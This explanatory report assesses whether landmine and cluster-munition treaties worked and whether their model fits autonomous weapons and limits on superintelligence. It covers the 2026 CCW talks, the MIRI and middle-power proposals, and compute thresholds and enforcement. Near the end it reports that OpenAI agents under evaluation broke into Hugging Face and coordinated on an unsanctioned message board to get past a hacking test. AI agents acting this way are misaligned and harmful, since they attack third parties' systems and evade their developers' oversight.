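Mine clearance in Mozambique was associated with a moderate average increase in local economic activity. The gains were much larger along roads and railways and in trading centres, and weak in thinly populated countryside. Places that had never had mines also benefited, because reopened routes connected them to more markets. Simulations suggest that the country would have gained considerably more if clearance had been centrally planned to start with the main transport routes.

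*Landmines: The Local Effects of Demining*, by Mounu Prem, Miguel Purroy and Juan Vargas, found a similar benefit in Colombia, covering 2004 to 2019. Humanitarian clearance after the conflict raised economic activity and students' test scores, but clearance during the conflict was followed by lower economic activity.

These studies are good evidence that clearing mines helps people, but weaker evidence that the treaty does, because clearance in Mozambique began before the treaty and foreign donors paid for much of it. The treaty probably did more to get the last minefields cleared than to start the work. Those last mines may have mattered less to the national economy, but they still endangered people living beside them.

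### Compliance under threat

Most members of the landmine treaty have never had to choose between obeying it and using mines against a dangerous neighbour. It has held up poorly where governments most feared invasion. Of the eight members that bordered Russia, only Norway and Russia's ally Belarus still accept that it binds them.

The war in Ukraine also tested members of the cluster munitions convention that supplied Ukraine with weapons. They had a strong reason to send cluster shells, but the survey reports no known forbidden transfer by any member since the convention took effect. Britain, France and Germany had destroyed their stocks years earlier, so they had none to send. Destroying stockpiles protects a ban even after a government regrets the ban, because rebuilding them takes time and money.

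Thailand's conduct in its 2025 border fighting with Cambodia suggests that legal commitments can matter in wartime. Thailand belongs to the landmine treaty but not to the cluster munitions convention. It used cluster munitions but kept its commitment on mines, and it denounced Cambodia for allegedly laying them. One country is weak evidence, especially since Ukraine, also a member of the landmine treaty, used mines.

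The table below rates the evidence that each treaty caused a change, which is often weaker than the evidence that the change happened. In the last column, it instead rates how well events have tested the rule.

| Treaty | Members' compliance | Holdouts' conduct | Harm to people | Survival under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Changed: strong evidence on stockpiles, moderate on clearance | Probably less trade and production: moderate evidence, with setbacks since 2022 | Less where land is clear: moderate evidence. World casualty total: weak evidence | Failed for most members bordering Russia: strong test |
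| Cluster munitions | Changed: strong evidence on stockpiles, moderate on use | Little change in use: weak evidence of any effect | Probably less, because stocks are gone: moderate evidence | Held except in Lithuania: moderate test |
| Arms trade | Better export laws: moderate evidence. Fewer dangerous sales: weak evidence | No clear change | No measured change | Members stayed, but fewer publish reports: weak test |
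| Nuclear ban | Little to change, since members had no warheads | No change in arsenals | Too early to measure | No member has left: weak test |

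## Autonomous weapons: the first attempt to apply the model to AI

Destroyed stockpiles are the best evidence that the earlier treaties had an effect. Under a treaty on autonomous weapons, there would be much less to destroy, because a weapon's autonomy often depends on software that an army can delete and later reinstall. Campaigners hoped that the landmine coalition's methods would work anyway. After thirteen years, most governments support them, but treaty negotiations have not begun.

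### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

In April 2013 a coalition of campaign groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, in London. Human Rights Watch coordinated it, and Jody Williams of the landmine campaign was among its founders. The coalition called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before armies began to use them, a demand as simple as the landmine campaign's.

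The CCW's members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 and agreed two years later to set up a group of government experts. At their review conference in December 2021 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, and no government started separate treaty talks outside the CCW.

The campaign now asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that nobody can meaningfully control. States would regulate the rest, for instance by limiting where and for how long an army may use them. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the ICRC divides the weapons in much the same way and that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for similar prohibitions.

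These rules would allow a navy to keep a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but would prohibit an army from using a drone that searches for people and attacks them. A drone that searches for and attacks tanks is harder to classify because tanks have crews inside.

The mixed demand makes it harder for opponents to argue that the campaign would outlaw missile defence, but it is less clear than a single ban. Officials can recognise a landmine, but under the mixed demand they would have to judge how much human control is "meaningful", much as arms exporters have to judge which risks are "overriding".

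### Why landmine tactics transfer badly

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, political scientists in Germany, compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They concluded that it relied too much on a strategy designed for different weapons.

Unlike a landmine, which is an object, autonomy is a function that an army can add to many weapons and switch on or off. A pilot may select a drone's target on one flight, and the drone's software may select it on the next. An inspector who took the drone apart would learn little about how its operators had used it.

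The second difficulty was that the harm was not yet visible. Landmine campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs, but in 2021 campaigners against autonomous weapons had little comparable evidence. They now have more, and *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) refers to reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. But it is hard to prove that a drone chose its own target, and in August 2026 experts still knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous attack aimed directly at people.

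The most shocking cases may also fall outside the treaty. According to WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026), American forces used AI to help select about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran. One was a girls' school in Minab, where the monitoring group Airwars counted more than 168 deaths. The US military has not published its investigation, so it is unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake. If a person approved the strike, even with little or no checking, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered it.

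Rosert and Sauer's third point was that these weapons have high military value, which the war in Ukraine has made more obvious. An enemy can stop a piloted drone by jamming its radio link, but a drone that can finish the attack alone may still hit its target. Governments also have several suppliers to choose from. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes how the AI company Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and reached an agreement with OpenAI the same day. OpenAI said the deal kept its models in the cloud, where nobody could build them directly into weapons.

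Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to argue mainly from human dignity. The campaign had often warned that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians, but engineers might solve that problem. Some roboticists, notably Ronald Arkin, have suggested that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers. The dignity argument is that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, so letting it decide to kill treats the victim as an object, however well the machine works.

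That argument is harder to refute with better technology, but it may persuade fewer governments. A soldier killed by an artillery shell also dies without anyone having considered him as an individual, and it is not obvious why being killed by an algorithm violates his dignity more. The argument also supports a narrower ban, since it hardly applies to weapons that attack missiles or empty vehicles.

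Campaigners had answers to much of this before 2021. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic argued from dignity in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), and Stop Killer Robots now makes "digital dehumanisation" one of its main themes. Campaigners also cite the ban on blinding lasers to show that states can act before there are many victims. That is a fair reply to the objection about visible harm but not to the one about military value, because few armies had come to depend on blinding lasers. The cluster munitions convention is a better precedent on military value, but it let armies keep alternatives such as the BONUS artillery shell, whereas a drone under heavy jamming may be unable to attack without autonomy.

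### Scientists and campaigners

Four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, before the large advocacy groups took up the issue. The committee later joined the campaign. In *When Scientists Become Activists* (2020), Matthew Bolton and Caitlin Mitchell describe a split between its experts and the professional campaigners. The experts' influence depended on their reputation for careful, independent judgement, while the campaigners needed a short message that groups in many countries could repeat.

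AI researchers and humanitarian groups also disagree about what the danger is. Many AI researchers fear cheap weapons that could kill on a large scale and spread to terrorists. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on risks from advanced technology, popularised this fear with its 2017 film *Slaughterbots*. Human Rights Watch and similar groups focus more on civilians, accountability and human control.

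Both groups want a treaty, but their reasons differ, and this affects which countries would need to join. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would achieve little if the main danger is mass production by great powers and leaks to terrorists, but it could be a useful start if the aim is to set a standard for the use of force.

### A large majority in the General Assembly

In 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. These took place over two days in May 2025 and were open to every UN member, including the many outside the CCW.

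In December 2025, the Assembly passed Resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, leaving the next step to the CCW. It could have turned its own consultations into negotiations, as it did with nuclear weapons. Supporters failed to secure further Assembly consultations for 2026.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) records in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. He also cites a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, and does not show what British voters would give up to get it.

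The 163 states outnumber the 113 that voted to start the nuclear ban talks in 2016, but they asked a consensus forum to negotiate an "instrument", which need not be a treaty. Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. Edwards gives the campaign's count of 130 countries in favour of a legally binding agreement. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts just over 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Only seven governments formally proposed a mandate together.

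Those seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Four of them had helped steer the cluster munitions talks, and four had led the proposal for nuclear ban negotiations, so they already look like a core group. But they asked for 25 days of negotiations inside the CCW in 2027, and their proposal did not say what the treaty should prohibit.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

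The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for their seventh review conference. The expert group had finished its work in September and produced a set of possible treaty elements. The United States and Russia had weakened the elements, but Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the elements were still a sufficient basis for negotiations. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who led the talks on a new mandate, had proposed completing a draft protocol by 2028.

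Before anyone could debate this, Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, had reported the day before that diplomats expected the objection and feared they would lose a day or more to it. From Tuesday the talks on autonomous weapons continued in informal sessions closed to the public.

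By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had reported clear majority support. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. Even so, they made up 77 per cent of the CCW's members, enough to win a vote under the two-thirds rule that the landmine and cluster munitions conferences used. In the CCW, they had to keep revising the mandate until nobody objected. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes.

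| Time | Proposed task for 2027–28 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol | This was Schialer's proposal |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" | Every key term was in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | The text would mainly specify and codify existing law |
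| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | It no longer had to be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Its legal force was left open |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Negotiation, prohibitions and restrictions were gone |

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States wanted voluntary norms. The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only at the end whether the result should be binding.

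Russia did not force all of these concessions at the last minute. WOZ reports that at a reception on the first evening, the Swiss adviser Reto Wollenmann showed the Peruvian delegate a compromise on his phone. His text would have led to negotiations and let states decide later whether the agreement would be legally or only politically binding. He then took it to the American and Russian representatives. At least one influential delegation was therefore prepared from the start to postpone the decision that mattered most to campaigners.

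### The Swiss defence and the critics

The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ministry said the outcome showed that progress was still possible despite international tensions, according to *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (Corriere del Ticino, 2026). The ministry also acknowledged that most states had wanted a mandate for a binding instrument, which the consensus rule had made impossible, and that the main work still lay ahead.

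Critics saw little progress. Løvold reported that Stop Killer Robots had urged states in October to reject any mandate that did not aim for a protocol, calling such a mandate a "meaningless waste of resources". Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, called the result an "empty agreement" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). One diplomat from a pro-treaty country said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

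The Swiss have a reasonable case if the new mandate is compared with the previous one. In 2023 the CCW's members told their experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, and the experts must now draft the instrument itself. Switzerland also had reason to present the result favourably, because its ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided. He said the talks should establish which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). But delegates had just removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text, so Russia can argue that they did not agree to produce any.

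Pro-treaty states also had a veto and could have rejected the text. Members of the cluster munitions convention had rejected a weak protocol in 2011, but they already had their ban. In 2026 the expert group's mandate was ending, so rejecting the text might have left treaty supporters with no negotiating forum unless one of them was willing to create one.

### Why no breakaway has started

| | May 1996 | November 2006 | November 2026 |
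|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
| What the CCW agreed | A protocol that restricted mines | Another year of discussion | Two years to draft an instrument |
| Support for going further | More than 40 states for a total ban | 46 states agreed to conclude a treaty three months later | 98 states for or open to a binding instrument |
| Who offered to host a meeting | Canada, on the last day | Norway, as the conference was ending | No government named in press reports |

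The campaign on autonomous weapons has at least twice as much declared support as the earlier campaigns had when they left the CCW, but it seems to lack a government to host a separate process. The Express Tribune reported that some observers and former military officials wanted states to be ready to consider another process, and Løvold wrote that serious states would now have to look elsewhere. Neither named a government that had offered to organise such a process.

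A government may still have made such an offer privately, and in 1996 Canada waited another five months before inviting others to sign a treaty. But the most committed governments had not been publicly preparing for a break. In September 2026 six of them cosponsored a forum in New York that called for negotiations to begin in the CCW, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

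They have some good reasons to wait. The new mandate lasts until 2028, and a government that is merely open to a binding treaty can say that the CCW deserves a chance to use it. If a host called a conference now, many of the 98 might stay away. Some countries that fear Russia are also reluctant to limit weapons they may need. Ukraine and Poland abstained on the Assembly's 2024 resolution, and a treaty that required European armies to give up an advantage in drone warfare would raise the same fears that led five countries to leave the landmine ban.

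Another reason, Wollenmann told WOZ, was that this was one of the last multilateral processes on the laws of war in which the United States, China and Russia still took part, and that their cooperation was valuable in itself. China is probably the best argument for staying. It did not join the United States and Russia in voting against the October resolution, and it has sometimes expressed support for a ban. Hiebert warns that this position is deliberately ambiguous, and that the Chinese military is meanwhile trying to automate nearly every aspect of warfare.

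Softer rules may not keep the great powers involved either. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a voluntary declaration on military AI in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed its successor, and the United States, China and Russia refused. Hiebert still thinks middle powers should preserve a code of conduct until the military powers see its value. The code would provide an agreed standard, but it would not bind anyone, and waiting would give armies more time to build their plans around autonomous weapons.

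Supporters can pursue a separate process while continuing to work in the CCW. The CCW kept discussing cluster munitions while Norway's coalition wrote its treaty. A government could host a drafting conference in 2027 and start from the expert group's elements, as Austria borrowed from the CCW's mines protocol in 1996. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay away, but any one of them can already block a binding treaty in the CCW.

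## Proposals for middle powers to limit advanced AI

Some campaigns want governments to prohibit dangerous kinds of AI in civilian as well as military use. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) sets out the demand of the campaign group ControlAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built by present methods to end in catastrophe. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development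 of Artificial Superintelligence* is meant for countries that cannot build superintelligence themselves.

| Proposal | What it bans | Who joins first | What makes outsiders follow | How members detect breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Uses and behaviours that governments have yet to choose | Any government | "Robust enforcement mechanisms", left to negotiators | Left to negotiators |
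| ControlAI | Developing superintelligence | The United States, then partners | Export controls, sanctions, shared intelligence | Tracking chips, satellite images of data centres |
| MIRI | Training above a set amount of computing, and some research | The United States and China | Denial of chips, sanctions, attacks as a last resort | Monitored chips, inspections, whistleblowers, national intelligence |
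| Middle-power proposal | Dangerous AI research, up to superintelligence | Any states with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Trade restrictions that rise to full isolation, and a claimed right of self-defence | A verification system such as MIRI's |

### Where to draw the line

The Global Call does not endorse any particular red line, but its examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons, letting it kill people without meaningful human control, and using it for mass surveillance. The United States and China have already agreed that humans should control nuclear launches, and UNESCO's members have adopted a recommendation against mass surveillance by AI, but neither commitment is legally binding.

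The Global Call for AI Red Lines has attracted support partly because it leaves its list of red lines open. Its launch release reported backing from more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations, and those numbers later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and two research institutes in Beijing. But a government can endorse red lines in general and still oppose every specific one proposed.

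By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any binding red lines of this kind. The Council of Europe's AI convention contains none, and the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons will run until 2028. In late November the UN Secretary-General asked for AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That timetable would end almost a year after the call's deadline.

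ControlAI makes a single demand, but an inspector could not tell from a half-trained model whether it would become superintelligent. MIRI's draft therefore limits the computing used to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic operations. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft requires monitoring of training that takes more than 10^22 operations and forbids training above 10^24. It also forbids further training of an existing model above 10^23. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10^25 operations, over ten times the 10^24 limit.

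Members would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. An owner with a small, unregistered cluster could break the reporting rule but hardly train a forbidden model. Several owners could train one by linking their clusters, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into training across many sites.

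A computing threshold, like the weight limit in the cluster munitions convention, applies to a feature that inspectors can check rather than a harm that nobody can measure in advance. It would cover many harmless models, so the draft lets a technical body approve training for narrow purposes such as medicine. That body could also lower the thresholds as better algorithms let developers achieve more with less computing.

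### Who would go first

ControlAI wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement. MIRI's draft would start as a treaty between the United States and China, which would run it through a council that decides unanimously. Either government could therefore block decisions, as in a consensus forum.

MIRI expects the two governments to work up to the treaty gradually, starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, but even this looks difficult. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models. In September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World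 leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

The middle-power proposal starts from this deadlock. A country that can neither build superintelligence nor stop others from building it may be tempted by the "Vassal's Wager", the proposal's term for allying with a great power and hoping it will still respect the country's independence after winning the race. The wager fails if the ally loses control of its AI, and even if it doesn't, nothing forces the ally to keep its promises. The proposal concludes that most middle powers would do better to band together and deter everyone, including their own allies.

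Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that middle powers build factories, robots and semiconductor plants that make them useful to the leading AI power, and bargain for safeguards before superintelligence arrives. This would be much less demanding than confronting Washington. But someone would still build superintelligence under this plan, so it offers no protection if nobody can control it.

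### What it takes to reach 20 per cent

The proposed treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. It would not require any particular country to join, so no single government could prevent it from taking effect. Until the thresholds were met, governments could join without cutting off trade with anyone, which would give the United States and China less reason to retaliate.

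The International Monetary Fund estimates 2025 world GDP at about $117 trillion, and the UN estimates world population at about 8.2 billion. The coalition would therefore need a combined GDP of about $23 trillion and a combined population of about 1.65 billion. The GDP shares below use market exchange rates.

| Group of states | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Activates the treaty? |
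|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | 7% | 30% | No |

Rich countries easily pass the GDP test but fall well short on population, because they produce far more per person than the world average. The second group in the table has 50% more GDP than it needs but is nearly 900 million people short. The remaining rich countries have too few people to fill that gap, so the group would have to recruit India or several of the largest developing countries.

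India could therefore demand large concessions for joining, because a coalition without it would need Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil all to join. These countries may have little wish to restrict AI. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that much of the global South gives priority to obtaining chips, data and computing power, which mostly come from the United States and China. A coalition would probably have to offer these countries technology or money to join.

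The population test strengthens the treaty's claim to represent more than rich countries. But a coalition that only just passed both tests would have a smaller economy than the United States, which accounts for about 26 per cent of world GDP, compared with about 17 per cent for China. Members would begin applying pressure at the threshold, but the coalition would need to grow well beyond it before that pressure became hard to bear.

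### Trade instead of stigma

The proposed treaty would create a market-pressure coalition, whose members would press outside states through trade, supply and sanctions rather than stigma. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider moved on to more dangerous research, members would together impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would set out the penalty for each breach in advance, so that no member had to decide alone whether to act.

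The landmine treaty imposes no such embargo, and its members trade freely with the United States and China. It could begin without much economic weight because each additional member was useful by itself. The middle-power coalition needs a minimum size, because a country that embargoed American AI services on its own would hurt itself badly and barely affect the United States.

Most of the coalition's members would have no superintelligence project to give up, but they would have to enforce the ban. By contrast, a landmine treaty member with a large stockpile had to give up its mines but had no duty to punish anyone. Enforcement could put pressure on governments that ignore public criticism, since Beijing would notice the loss of an export market as quickly as Washington would.

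The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for trade rules against outsiders, since it bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members. American chemical manufacturers lobbied for ratification in 1997 partly because they did not want to lose that trade. But the United States had helped write the convention and had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so the trade rule only had to help a willing government overcome domestic opposition.

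### What middle powers could withhold

The coalition's most valuable asset would be the supply chain for AI chips, which depends on a few companies, according to MIRI. American companies, mostly NVIDIA, design the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory that AI chips use.

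Through ASML, the Netherlands, with about 1 per cent of world GDP, has more leverage over AI than many larger economies. But ASML develops and builds part of its machines' light source in California, which gives Washington some leverage over the company. None of ASML's most advanced machines has gone to China, largely because of American pressure, so the coalition would change little for China by withholding them. Stopping processors from reaching the United States would do more damage, but it would need the cooperation of Taiwan, which depends on American support against China.

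A cut-off would also take years to work fully, because companies would keep the chips they had. MIRI relies on these gradually wearing out and becoming obsolete. China is trying to replicate each step in the supply chain, though MIRI thinks its progress is slow. The coalition would have less leverage next time if it provoked the United States into doing the same.

More countries control access to customers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a country that hosts no leading developer but can use its market, regional weight or regulation to influence how companies deploy their models. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A single country can do that without a treaty, but a company is more likely to give up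 one market than to redesign its product for it.

The EU and Indian markets are large, but closing them would not cripple the American economy. Together they bought about $750 billion of American goods and services in 2024, or roughly 2.5 per cent of US GDP. The damage to technology companies and supply chains could be much worse than one would expect from that figure. However, a complete break would probably hurt Europe more than the United States, because Europe has a smaller economy and sells more to the United States than it buys.

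Members could also withhold capital, though investors have rarely changed the behavior of companies whose customers are as eager as those of the leading AI developers. Talent is even harder to control. MIRI's draft would make it illegal for members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, and would offer former AI developers paid positions in safer work. The offer might attract some of them, but the prohibition would have less effect on a Canadian or French researcher in San Francisco who did not plan to return home.

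### Catching an outsider

Until a great power joins, the coalition would have no inspectors in that country's data centres. Miotti points out that these use as much electricity as small cities and are easy to track from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

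The coalition would therefore have to rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and the accused government could dispute their findings. Because each penalty depends on a specific breach, a government already worried about the cost of an embargo would have a defensible reason to ask for more evidence.

### Retaliation and self-defence

Miotti reports that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which the company then had to disable. G7 leaders meanwhile discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), and a government hoping to join such a scheme is unlikely to lead an embargo.

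Under the proposal, members would act at the same time so that a great power could not single out the first to move. This may spread the initial retaliation across members, but the United States could still approach them separately and offer one of them lower tariffs or continued military protection in return for leaving. The coalition could set heavy penalties for leaving, though these would also discourage countries from joining. It would probably hold only if its members' leaders believed that superintelligence might destroy their countries.

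A great power would also be more likely to retaliate if it believed superintelligence was close. According to the proposal, even complete isolation might not stop such a power from pursuing superintelligence, because victory would be worth almost any temporary loss. The coalition therefore needs to form early, while most of the governments it has to recruit still see the danger as remote.

For that last stage, the proposal treats the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members can claim a right of self-defence. MIRI's draft also permits narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Its council, which includes the United States and China, would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate.

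The legal claim is weak. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is far from that. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Members also could not reduce a non-member's Charter rights by agreeing among themselves. Above all, the most likely targets are in two countries with nuclear weapons, so a threat to attack them would be hard to believe.

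Ideally, the proposal would never reach that stage. It predicts that as the coalition grew, each great power would see that it could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last one outside would then have to follow. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers some support, using game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium. That conclusion depends on what governments believe, because leaders who expect to control superintelligence have a strong incentive to race, while those who think nobody could control it have nothing to gain by building it first.

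### What governments have signed

No government appears to have publicly endorsed the middle-power treaty or MIRI's draft. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada support ControlAI's call for binding limits that could extend to a ban, but they do not speak for their governments.

The nearest thing to a middle-power coalition on AI came from Finland and Norway on 21 September 2026, when leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the European Commission launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They called for mandatory testing before companies release their most advanced models. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes agreed capability thresholds. The call contains no prohibition and no penalty for countries that don't join. Stanciuc's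 *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that the United States, China and India were among the countries that had not signed by 22 September.

In November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They promised common methods for evaluating models and better incident reporting, and the developers agreed to build in ways to shut models down, even during training. OpenAI and Anthropic could sign the declaration partly because it bans nothing.

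The 20 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call have about 15 per cent of world GDP and 6 per cent of world population. Adding Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, which signed in Paris but had not joined the call, brings the totals to about 25 and 9 per cent. Governments already willing to sign a document about controlling AI could therefore meet the economic test, but they have less than half the required population. They would also have to accept a far more demanding commitment than either document contains.

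British prime minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, Stanciuc reports. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers.

### Treaty texts for use after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, also writing for Chatham House, doubt that governments will accept serious limits on AI until a disaster makes inaction too damaging. They want states to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties with agreed red lines that would trigger particular responses if crossed. Governments could settle the main obligations before the need was urgent and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and funding, until the treaty was about to take effect.

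The paper's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A US-led draft was ready years before political support arrived. AI treaties would have to be more flexible, because nobody knows which crisis will come. The paper therefore suggests separate modules that governments could combine to suit the crisis, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen or a failure of financial systems. It leaves open which states would join first, so a core group of middle powers could do the drafting.

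A crisis may still produce little international cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues contrast the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stronger international banking rules, with the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments blamed one another and mostly acted alone. They expect lasting rules to be most likely when the harm is undeniable, affects all the major powers alike and occurs in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions.

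In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Finland and Norway issued their call two months later, referring to AI systems that had recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". The incident was a small test of the paper's conditions, but it met few of them, since an American company's agents had attacked another company's platform and China had suffered no comparable harm. Governments also had no agreed text to take up. MIRI's draft had existed since the previous November, but no group of states had negotiated it.

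## Does the landmine model fit prohibitions on AI?

Supporters of international limits on AI disagree about how much they can borrow from the landmine campaign. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues want concerned states to copy the cluster munitions process for autonomous weapons. They accept that the resulting treaty would not bind the largest military powers at first, but expect its standards to spread. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, is more sceptical about limits on the most advanced AI. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that governments can copy the red lines and crisis hotlines of nuclear arms control but not its means of enforcement.

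Both could be right, because they are writing about different prohibitions. The argument for using the landmine model on AI depends on six premises:

1. Campaigners can show people the harm.
2. Negotiators can define what they are banning, and somebody will notice a breach.
3. Each member's restraint reduces the harm, even if other states carry on.
4. States can do without the banned thing.
5. Stigma affects companies and states outside the treaty.
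6. A partial treaty does not make matters worse.

If all six are true, willing governments should write a ban now instead of waiting for the United States and China.

### 1. Campaigners can show the harm

Landmine campaigners could bring survivors to a conference. But according to Kamnerdrat, the threat from autonomous weapons is "entirely anticipatory", which has let opponents dismiss the campaign against them as alarmist.

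The best-known case of AI agents escaping their developer's control left no injured survivors. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the Hugging Face platform over six days, according to an investigation by the AI research institute METR. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The agents were trying to get past a test of their hacking ability.

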